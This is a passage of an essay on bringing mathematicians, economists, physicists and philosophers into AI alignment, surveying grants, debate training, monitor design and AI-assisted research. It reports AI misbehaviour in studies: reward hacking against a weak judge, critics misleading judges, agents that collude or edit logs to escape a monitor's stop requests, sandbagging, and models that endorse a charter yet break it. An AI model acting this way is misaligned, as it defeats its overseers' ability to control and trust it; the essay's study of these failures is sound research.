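Irving modelled his two possible worlds, Adversaria and Basinland, on a 1995 paper in which the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that different answers to open questions in complexity theory would imply. Impagliazzo wanted to show which open questions would determine which world is real, and didn't try to guess the answer.

Partial solutions add up in Basinland, but in Adversaria one weak part can be fatal, and a partial solution may do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose a design has ten parts, each built by a different specialist, and each part works with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The design succeeds 11% of the time if all ten parts must work, as they might have to in Adversaria, and 88% of the time if any seven are enough, as they might be in Basinland.

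Basinland therefore suits a large field that tries many separate approaches, with some people assembling the pieces. A specialist team there could also connect a few pieces badly and still succeed.

Adversaria seems to favour a polymath or a strong integrator, but a lone designer will probably miss the same holes when checking her design that she missed when building it. A better arrangement for Adversaria may be a small group that builds the system and a large, varied group of outsiders who try to break it. The outsiders don't need to know all the fields, because each only has to find one working attack.

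Irving allows that how people train and deploy AI may determine which world we live in. He thinks learning which kinds of training make alignment robust and which make it fragile is one of the questions that could help settle this. He also warns that we could live in Basinland without anyone knowing it. A team that can't tell which world it is in has to plan for Adversaria or accept the risk of being wrong.

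### Recruiting famous mathematicians

People in the field have argued for years about whether to approach Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 2022 a pseudonymous forum user, P., drafted an email to him and asked other users for objections. Several readers thought the draft was pushy and might do harm. P. also quoted Yudkowsky, who had said that MIRI would pay Tao to work on the problem if he wanted to, but that all of Yudkowsky's advisers said people at that level won't work on problems that don't interest them.

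Colbourn (2023) made the most detailed proposal in *Offer the world's most intelligent/capable/qualified people a ridiculous amount of money*. He suggested offering about $5 million, and possibly far more, for a year's work in a prestigious fellowship that would start with a two-week retreat. A panel of leading alignment researchers would choose the recruits. Colbourn thought alignment might suit a lone genius better than climate change does, because a small group could accept a proof and build it into a single AI system, whereas a new energy source still has to be adopted around the world. By the time he published the proposal, he considered a global halt to advanced AI development more urgent.

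Colbourn replies to Yudkowsky that somebody should try it and see. That is reasonable as far as money and talent go, but the trial would still face the objection about judgement. If alignment researchers can't recognise progress, a panel of them can't reliably pick the people who will make it, and nobody could say at the end of the year whether the recruits had succeeded.

Some eminent people have since moved into the field, and their cases suggest that the advisers were half right. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had long known about alignment, joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on it for a year, after readers of his blog asked what would persuade him to and the company made a serious offer. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto won a Fields Medal in July 2026 and took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe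 superintelligence* reports that he had already spent years worrying about AI. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could lead to human extinction. Both men were interested before they had an offer. Huawei, a Chinese technology company, has hired four Fields medallists, but Colbourn notes that they kept working close to their earlier research.

In September 2026 Tsimerman announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which he co-founded. It plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, with an initial $10 million (Hemmadi 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*). Even if it spent all of that on the first 30 visitors, each would cost about $330,000, a fifteenth of what Colbourn proposed. Mathematicians at that level seem to cost less than people feared, provided they care about the problem.

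Tsimerman says mathematicians are comfortable working on problems where nobody yet has the right ideas. This is a fair point against Yudkowsky's claim about feedback, because a pure mathematician can spend ten years on a conjecture without knowing whether the approach will work. But a finished proof can show that it did, and alignment may offer no comparable test. The institute also plans to bypass peer review when it is too slow, which will get ideas out sooner and leave more of the judging to readers. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, so there is no work to judge yet.

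A recruit who misjudges the problem can also make things worse. In *mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a mathematician reports that some of the best people in the field are going to OpenAI without having thought about extinction for five minutes. They might make AI more capable but no safer. Colbourn considered this a significant risk of his own plan.

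### What happens when someone writes the problem down

MIRI tried an early version of Irving's advice. People in the same discussion recall that in about 2012-2014 it presented alignment as a mathematical problem and tried to separate out parts that mathematicians would enjoy. It later mostly gave up hope of finishing its technical agenda in time. One participant now thinks the core of alignment is conceptual, and that newcomers can't feasibly be shown the parts that matter. Another says that many of the open problems are either too hard or too badly defined. For example, some theories of choice need a way to reason about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. A philosopher has to decide what properties such a method should have before a mathematician can look for one.

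Where researchers did find a precise statement, they made progress that outsiders could check. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives an example based on the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Because each program's cooperation depends on the other's, one might expect them never to cooperate.

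The two programs do cooperate. Let *φ* be the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of *φ* exists, each program will eventually find it and cooperate, so *φ* will be true. The standard axioms of arithmetic can prove this "if" statement. Martin Löb's theorem shows that whenever these axioms prove "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*", they also prove *φ*. So a proof of *φ* exists, and both programs find it and cooperate. As long as the axioms prove only true statements about the programs, neither program can be exploited, because a program that follows the rule never cooperates with one that doesn't cooperate in return.

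Levine credits the theorem to six people, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, the first two names on Soares's list of researchers who don't speed each other up. Another researcher then adapted the argument to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, and a later group checked proofs of this kind by computer. How long the search must be is still an open problem, and a logician could start on it now. This is a small-scale example of stacking, and it involved a problem that someone had stated exactly.

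But a logician won't learn from checking the proof whether the theorem makes AI safer. Today's AI systems don't decide what to do by searching for proofs in arithmetic. Levine also points out that AI agents able to read one another this well might collude against the people they work for. To judge what the theorem is worth, someone has to know how real systems make decisions and whom their cooperation would help.

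### Making claims easier to check

Cryptographers have faced a similar difficulty, since a code that nobody has broken yet may still be weak. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants to copy their approach. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman Kalai. RESI plans to define safety goals precisely, state every assumption, and prove what a mechanism guarantees under those assumptions. It argues that testing can find failures but can't rule out a whole class of them.

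Specialists can divide the work of judging an argument much more easily when its assumptions are explicit. Suppose an economist proves that a system will report its abilities honestly if three conditions hold. Other economists can check the proof. A machine learning researcher who can't follow it can still test the condition about what the system knows, and a philosopher can question the condition about whose interests count. Without the list of conditions, the researcher and the philosopher would have to understand the entire argument to find the part they could help with.

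RESI also proposes studying *composition*, which is whether guarantees survive when people combine the parts. They often don't. For example, a monitor might always send a stop request when the activity log shows something dangerous, and an AI agent might always obey stop requests. Both guarantees may be correct, but if the agent can edit the log, the combination is still unsafe, even though neither specialist has made a mistake. With a theorem about composition, the two specialists would know in advance what they have to check about each other's work, such as who can write to the log. A team with enough theorems of this kind would depend less on an integrator to notice such problems.

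It is usually easier to demonstrate that a proposal fails than that it works. The economist may need months to explain her proof, but anyone can understand a recording of the agent deleting a line from the log. A field that can't recognise a solution may still be able to reject bad proposals, which is some defence against Yudkowsky's billion dollars of noise. This only works for failures that people can produce with existing systems, so a method that breaks down only on superintelligent systems would pass.

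Precise definitions also create a risk that people will prove the wrong thing. Levine imagines an AI tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. A computer can confirm that every proof is correct, but the tool sometimes proves a weaker statement than the user wanted. The user can spot the difference because she knows what she meant. In alignment, the statement might be "this system will do what people intend", and specialists in each field have reasons to question a different word in it.

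### Could anyone judge the whole?

Yudkowsky's standard is that a judge must be able to do the work, but judging is often easier than doing. Most people can check a solved sudoku faster than they could solve it, and Harry Collins could tell gravitational-wave physicists' answers from weaker ones without being able to do their research. But Collins was judging answers to questions on which the specialists largely agreed, and he needed years among them to learn whom to trust. Alignment researchers disagree even about whether their problem is hard, so a judge who spent ten years among them might learn only what each camp thinks of the others, and still not know whom to trust.

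A panel of specialists could make some progress without a polymath. Each specialist would check the claims in their own field, and an integrator would check that every assumption one part of a proposal makes is met by another part. Suppose the proposal contains one false assumption, with a one-in-five chance that it falls between two fields. If the panel catches 95% of false assumptions within a field but only half of those between fields, it will miss the error 14% of the time. Ten of those percentage points come from assumptions between fields, so the panel would gain more from a better integrator than from better specialists.

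A polymath might handle the assumptions between fields better, but would still have to find the unwritten ones. Some of those may belong to a fifth field. For example, a security engineer would immediately question the off-switch game's assumption that no stranger can press the switch.

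## What mixed teams have done in alignment so far

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, the largest deliberate attempt so far to bring specialists from other fields into alignment. The project has produced few results yet. Two older efforts, research on AI debate and Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave, have had more time.

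### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capability. It helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans and funded 60 projects. The £27 million fund averages about £450,000 a project, with grants ranging from £50,000 to £1 million.

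The institute calls the effort multidisciplinary, and the 60 projects span mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields. But mixing disciplines within a team was not among the criteria, so each team may still have come from a single field.

Several of the known awards each went to people from a single field. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who lead one project, are both economists. So are Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak, whose project is on trust between people and AI systems (TSE, *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!*, 2026). Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are physicists who study how networks train. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced a grant to three of its investigators, who will study whether AI models can detect when people are testing them.

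One award does cross departments. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project led by John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering, with Benjamin Van Roy and Ramesh Johari from management science and engineering. They will study what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. These fields share a lot of mathematics, so the researchers have less to explain to each other than an engineer and a moral philosopher would.

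This is a handful of the 60 projects, and the names of lead investigators leave out students and other staff, so the true share of mixed teams could be much higher. But on this evidence, the Project looks more like a large field trying separate approaches than a collection of small mixed teams.

The UK AI Security Institute itself helps connect the fields. According to the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, grantees can get help shaping their projects and can discuss ideas with an experienced alignment researcher. That researcher does part of an integrator's job. An economist can ask the researcher whether an assumption fits real models, even without a machine learning expert on the team. But the researcher is less likely to catch an assumption that the economist never thought to mention.

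The fund also has to judge work from many fields. The UK AI Security Institute lists seven expert advisers for it, most of them computer scientists or AI researchers. One holds a post in psychology and neural science, and none has a listed post in economics or philosophy. Expert reviewers also assessed the full proposals, so economists may still have judged the economics work.

In February the institute said it would open a second round that summer. It now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

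### Economists and the supervisor's own bias

Bergemann, Morris and their colleague Andrew Koh published a paper from their project in September 2026. It presents results on sandbagging and also covers scalable oversight, particularly the case where a weak AI system supervises a stronger one. The supervisor may have preferences of its own, a familiar problem in economics.

Suppose a strong AI system has to decide how much grain a country should buy for its reserve. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 million tonnes, and only the strong system can see it. That system prefers to buy 0.3 million tonnes too much. A weaker AI system, the monitor, can see this bias but not the right amount, and would itself prefer to buy 0.1 million tonnes too much. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the amount bought and the amount it wants.

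The monitor chooses a reward schedule for the strong system from a menu. Each schedule cancels one bias by reducing the system's reward for every tonne it buys. With the schedule for a bias of 0.3, the strong system buys exactly the right amount. But the monitor prefers it to buy 0.1 too much, so it would rather pick the schedule for 0.2.

Bergemann and colleagues prevent this by adding two extreme actions to every schedule, such as buying 1.8 million tonnes or selling 0.8 million. They set the rewards so that the strong system takes an extreme action only if its remaining bias pushes its target below 0 or above 1. If the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2, it gets its preferred amount nine times out of ten, but when the right amount is above 0.9, the strong system buys 1.8 million tonnes. This raises the monitor's average loss to about 0.056, compared with 0.01 under the honest schedule,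 so the monitor picks the honest one. They prove that this works for any bias in the monitor, as long as the designer knows an upper limit on the bias.

A machine learning researcher would probably ask what happens when the monitor makes an honest mistake. In the model, the monitor sees the strong system's bias perfectly, but a real monitor would have to infer it, for example from the system's written reasoning. A monitor that mistakenly believes the bias is 0.2 also causes the strong system to buy 1.8 million tonnes one time in ten. The human's average loss is then about 0.081, compared with about 0.009 without the extreme actions. These actions keep a biased monitor honest, but they make this mistake nearly nine times as harmful.

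The theorem is still useful, but applying it would take both engineers and economists. Engineers can use it to decide what to measure, namely how accurately a monitor can estimate another system's bias, and economists could look for a menu that tolerates errors. The economists proved the theorem without an engineer on the team, although Koh is affiliated with Google DeepMind as well as Columbia University.

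The paper is preliminary and theoretical, and its authors hope it will lead to "more serious empirical work". They leave change over time to later work, though the grant announcement included how AI systems adapt to users over time among its topics. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), another theory paper, cited their work the following month. Other theorists have therefore noticed it quickly, but the citation isn't evidence that anyone has built the mechanism.

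### Physicists and the training algorithm

Silverstein and Ganguli's project concerns the *optimiser*, the algorithm that adjusts a network's internal numbers during training. Many optimisers behave like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height represents the network's error. Friction slows the ball until it settles, but it's hard to predict where. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), in which the ball rolls without friction but gets heavier as the error falls, so it slows down near good solutions.

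Because the total energy stays constant, physicists can predict how often the ball will visit each setting of the network once it has moved around chaotically for long enough. In a simple version of the method, the probability density of a setting is proportional to

(*F* - *F*₀)^(-*k*)

where *F* is the network's error at that setting, *F*₀ is the lowest error the designer expects, and *k* sets how strongly the method favours low error. If *k* is 10, a setting with twice as much excess error has a density about 1,000 times lower.

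The method had worked well in some scientific applications but poorly on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) gives a reason. A transformer weights earlier words by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Rotating both sets together leaves every comparison unchanged. In physics, a symmetry of this kind implies a conserved quantity, which here is a form of angular momentum. The ball can end up using its fixed supply of energy on rotations that don't reduce the error.

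They fixed this by adding unlearned vectors that give the rotation a preferred direction. On the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the modified method became competitive with SOAP, a more complicated optimiser that needs more memory.

This work is a good example of combining knowledge from two fields. Silverstein brought an optimiser from physics, and Daniel Kunin had already studied how symmetries affect the training of networks. Vasudev Shyam works at Zyphra, an AI company. The result was also easy to check, because anyone can train a model both ways and compare the errors. Psychologists who study groups call such an answer highly demonstrable.

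So far, however, the result has improved training but hasn't made AI safer. The project's larger aim is to predict which solution training will find and to steer training towards aligned ones. The formula alone can't do that, because it depends only on the error. If an aligned network and a deceptive one have the same error, they have the same density, and which type training finds will depend on how many settings of each type there are. Someone has to find a measurable difference between the two types before a physicist can steer training towards either. The researchers plan to test whether they can favour complex, aligned solutions over simpler, misaligned ones, which assumes that aligned solutions are more complex.

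Not everyone the Project funds is new to alignment. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists Ganguli among the recipients of a $16.6 million round of grants in April 2022.

### Debate and the missing human judge

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as an alignment method in 2018. A year later, Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote the OpenAI paper that called for social scientists to join AI safety research.

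They hoped that the best strategy in a debate would be to give true and useful answers. For example, one AI system might recommend Bali for a holiday, and the other might point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The first could reply that an express service takes only two weeks. The human judge has to recognise which argument settles the matter, but doesn't need to know about passports in advance.

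OpenAI thought debate might help judges above a certain level of ability reach better answers than they could alone, while debaters would exploit the biases of judges below it. Machine learning researchers couldn't easily find out whether people are above that level, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play all the roles, including those of the AI systems. Psychologists and other social scientists could run these without any background in machine learning. The work was unusually easy to divide because the two groups only had to agree on the rules of the game.

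*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experiments that followed, which gave mixed results. In the first tests with human debaters and judges, which used questions about long texts, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were copies of GPT-4. Other researchers found that debate helped more consistently when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

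Kenton and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind when they did the work, then used debate to train a model. One copy of the model, Alice, solved mathematics problems, and another, Bob, criticised the solutions. A weaker model judged each answer by voting on it eight times. If Alice got six votes, its reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers kept the correct answers out of this training and used them only to measure the results.

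When Alice trained without a critic, she learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is called *reward hacking*. With Bob's criticism, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Staying accurate as training continues matters more than the extra two points, because on problems without known answers nobody can tell when to stop training. When the researchers used an even weaker judge, Alice learned to exploit it sooner, but another round of debate made up for that.

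The result depended on a length limit. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won nearly every debate because the judge favoured long answers. A 150-word limit fixed this, but it also kept Bob from explaining complicated objections. In a similar experiment at about the same time, another group found that its critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study biases such as giving long arguments too much weight. Kenton and colleagues could find and correct this bias by trial and error because their judge was an AI model and they knew the right answers. Their experiment provides little evidence about whether people would make better judges, or whether the same word limit would help them. The machine learning part of the 2019 proposal has advanced further than the part about people, at least in this line of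 work.

Alignment researchers have also started to build on debate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a review of *safety cases* (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), lists a 2025 sketch by Irving and three colleagues of how debate could support one. The sketch outlines a future argument and is far from showing that a deployed system is safe.

### Philosophers and Claude's constitution

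Askell later moved to Anthropic and led the writing of its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should act and why. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, also contributed. The constitution is probably the most widely used product of a mixed team in alignment, because Anthropic trains its models on it. The philosophers wrote the principles, and machine learning researchers had to find out whether training could teach them to a model.

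In experiments on older Claude models, described in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Explaining reasons apparently taught the model something more general than correct answers did, which suggests that the philosophers' explanations were useful and not just their rules.

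Seven months later Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), was less favourable. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since some methods can generalize well while most don't. But Lindsey's judgement is a reason not to conclude too much from a single test.

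Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined one way midtraining can fail. Midtraining means training a model on many documents about the desired behaviour before it learns to act as an assistant. Their models acted as dispatchers in a fictional trading world. They trained some models on documents about a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

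When the charter and profit later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still knew and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a philosopher who checked the training by talking to the model could easily conclude that it had adopted the charter's principles.

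Another experiment tested rules that the charter documents covered but the later examples never required. One model followed two such rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them, while a smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of these two rules with general descriptions. A written principle therefore had some effect on its own, but the models learned it much more reliably when the documents also demonstrated how to apply it.

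This would affect how philosophers and engineers divide their work. If the philosophers hand over a finished document and leave, the engineers have to invent the examples, and may choose ones that miss the point of a principle or contradict it by accident. It would be safer if the philosophers helped write the examples and checked them for conflicts, and if the engineers showed the philosophers how the model acts as well as what it tells people. Baines and colleagues used a made-up world and simplified training, and caution that AI companies may use better methods. Even so, 164 bad examples out of 8,192 are few enough that a team could miss them.

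### Translation, fellowships and single-field work

Vocabulary doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty in these cases. Economists assumed a monitor that makes no mistakes, and the physicists' formula doesn't distinguish aligned networks from deceptive ones. A shared glossary would not have solved either problem. Published papers rarely record misunderstandings at meetings, though, so translating between fields could have caused more trouble than the papers show.

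Researchers at the University of Bath and elsewhere collected 172 papers and analysed 85 in full for *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, the review that names translation between domains as the main barrier. Their database search covered only papers it classed as computer science and ended in November 2023. One person sorted all the passages from the papers into themes. The review also predates all the Alignment Project's grants. It is therefore better evidence of what people writing for computer scientists thought about working with other fields than of what went wrong in actual teams.

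Fellowships such as Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, bring researchers from other disciplines into alignment. To find out whether a background in biology or philosophy helped these fellows, someone would have to compare them with equally able fellows who had trained in machine learning and had similar mentors. Publication counts alone don't show this, including those from MATS and Anthropic's fellowship.

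Researchers from a single field have produced at least as much that others can use as mixed teams have. Examples include the off-switch game, the theorem on linear contracts and Google DeepMind's debate training. But single-field teams tend to take on problems that someone has already stated precisely, so this doesn't show that they are better. The debate training also used an existing idea.

### How many projects a fair comparison would need

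The 60 Alignment Project grants are too few to settle which kind of team is more likely to make a breakthrough, even with complete records. If 30 of the teams were mixed and 30 were not, and each mixed team had a 2% chance of a breakthrough while each of the others had a 1% chance, there would be about a 40% chance that no team made one. A funder would need roughly 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

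More common outcomes are easier to study. A funder could randomly assign an integrator to half of its teams and record whether anyone outside each team used its results within two years. If integrators raised the share of projects whose results were used from 30% to 60%, a study with about 40 projects in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would need about 80 projects in all, a third more than the institute funded in its first round.

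## AI systems as collaborators with broad knowledge

An AI model trained on text from nearly every field could take over part of an integrator's job, or make some of the specialists unnecessary. A specialist can ask it about fields she never studied, a mixed team can use it to explain its members' work to one another, and it can do research across fields itself. All three uses depend on advice from a model, and alignment researchers don't yet know how far people can rely on models.

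### Knowledge of other fields on demand

Working knowledge of three neighbouring fields takes years to acquire. An economist can now get an explanation of reinforcement learning from an AI system in a minute and ask as many follow-up questions as she likes. She can also describe her problem and ask whether anyone in another field has met it before, which helps her find results she doesn't know exist.

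The best evidence about what this does for specialists comes from a randomised experiment at Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 791 employees, and a 2025 draft covered 776 of them. In mid-2024, each employee spent a day developing an idea for a real problem in their own business unit, such as baby care or grooming. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Every pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who didn't know which solutions had involved AI then scored each one for quality.

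| Who worked on the problem | Solutions | Quality gain, in standard deviations | Share rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | (baseline) | 5.8% |
| A pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| A pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.37 standard deviations would move a typical solution from the middle of the baseline group to about the 64th percentile. For someone who already had AI, adding a human partner hardly raised the average score. Pairs with AI produced more of the very best solutions, which may matter more for alignment than the average does. But the difference was only about 19 solutions against 12, and could be chance.

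The experts also rated how technical each solution was. Among people working alone without AI, research staff proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed market-focused ones. With AI, this difference disappeared, with no apparent loss of quality. AI also helped employees who rarely worked on new products. Working alone with it, they did about as well as pairs that included someone with more experience.

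These results probably overstate what a model can do for a specialist in alignment. Research and commercial staff at one company have much more in common than a machine learning engineer and a moral philosopher. The participants also didn't need to know whether the model's advice was right, because evaluators with backgrounds in both business and technology judged their work.

The experiment did test one kind of judgement, by having everyone start with five ideas and pick one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for guessing. The AI users still developed better ideas, because all five of theirs tended to be better. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that a model tends to affirm what people propose, whereas a coworker objects. Poorer selection is a worrying side effect in a field that is short of good judgement.

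Specialist knowledge also affects how much people get from a model. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did for each instruction. A machine learning researcher could find Carroll's theorem on linear contracts by asking a model, but she would still have to think to ask what happens if the worst possible output is below zero.

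### Translating between specialists

A model can also help specialists from different fields understand each other. It can point out that an economist and an engineer mean different things by "reward", or restate a theorem for someone who doesn't know the notation. It can do this for many people at once, which a person in that role can't.

The pairs at Procter & Gamble offer some indirect evidence. Without AI, their solutions tended to be either clearly technical or clearly commercial, probably because one member dominated. With AI, their solutions were spread more evenly between the two, which modestly reduces the disciplinary capture that the National Academies warn about.

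It's hard to tell how much of the AI's benefit came from replacing a colleague. AI raised the quality of individuals' work by 0.37 standard deviations but raised the quality of pairs' work by only about 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that roughly 60% of the individuals' gain came from help that a human partner would otherwise have given. They call this estimate indicative because pairs and individuals used the tool differently.

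Suppose four specialists communicate through an AI model, and each specialist's link to it conveys ideas correctly in both directions with probability 0.95. All four links then work 81% of the time, compared with 53% for the six direct links among four people if each works with probability 0.9. But a single error by the model can reach everyone. If it gives the economist and the engineer the same wrong account of a theorem, they will agree and have no reason to look further. They can protect themselves by each predicting, without the model's help, what the design will do in the same case. They still have to decide what to give up when two fields' demands conflict, because better translation doesn't settle whose interests count.

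### Research across fields

In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics, some of which connected distant areas. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces a curved space with a different kind of object. It uses a construction from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long periods. He found the trick, and two papers that had developed it, in the AI's solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". The model used a method that specialists had worked out to make the kind of connection that defenders of the polymath expect to need one well-read mind.

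*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in mathematics within a few months. The most famous was probably the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models, solved on November 20.

People still have to understand and use the results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them. He adds that people could also hand this task to AI models. That would be riskier in alignment, because somebody has to check that a theorem's assumptions describe real systems.

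Models can also fill all the roles on a team. In *Beyond Brainstorming*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI agents, usually three, discuss a topic in AI research for four rounds and then write a research proposal. For comparison, a single agent repeatedly revised its own ideas. Each arrangement produced 1,000 proposals, which two other AI models scored from 1 to 10.

| Who wrote the proposal | Score from Qwen3-32B | Score from o1-mini |
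|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 7.75 | 7.52 |
| Agents from different disciplines | 8.52 | 8.09 |
| Junior and senior agents together | 8.48 | 8.09 |
| Junior agents only | 7.73 | 7.56 |

In a separate blind comparison, human reviewers preferred a group's proposal to a single agent's in 35 of 40 pairs. Chen, Tong and colleagues also describe a leader as a catalyst, but their figures don't support this well. Groups with a leader outscored groups without one by only 0.11 points with the first model and 0.02 points with the second.

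Every agent was a copy of the same model, DeepSeek-V3, so their disciplines and seniority came only from the instructions. The single agent had all the knowledge that the interdisciplinary group had, but made less use of it. At least for this model, having all the knowledge in one agent was apparently not enough.

A bigger weakness is that nobody carried out the proposals, so the scores measure only how good an idea looks. The scoring also favoured the interdisciplinary groups, because one criterion was how well a proposal integrated different perspectives. With the first model, that score rose by 1.57 points, while the score for workability rose by 0.34. With the second model, the workability score rose by only 0.05.

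Models now do a good deal of research too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced regular figures on how far AI is building its own successors. By the company's estimate, Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic based the estimate on about 15,000 tasks drawn from internal records, and had Claude itself judge how much of each kind of task it had done.

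### Checkable and open-ended work

AI's success in mathematics may be weak evidence of how well it can do research that nobody can check quickly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Its evidence includes a test from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), in which AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to work on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

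Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may undervalue a different approach to it. The evidence from inside Anthropic is more favourable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its success rate against human researchers rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

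Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and points to a benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. He acknowledges that AI may be improving more slowly at conceptual reasoning and research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, than at other skills. Yudkowsky and others think alignment needs those two skills most. If Todd is right about the pace, models could still become competent in a second field before a specialist who starts learning it today.

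### AI systems doing alignment research

Some alignment problems can already be checked well enough for AI to work on them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten such problems, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests. For each problem, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing their results.

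The researchers scored the agents' methods by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result they closed. If a model was honest 40% of the time and training raised this to 70%, the method had closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that didn't improve on one of the tests would score zero.

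The agents made progress on all ten problems. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, while largely preserving the models' general ability.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

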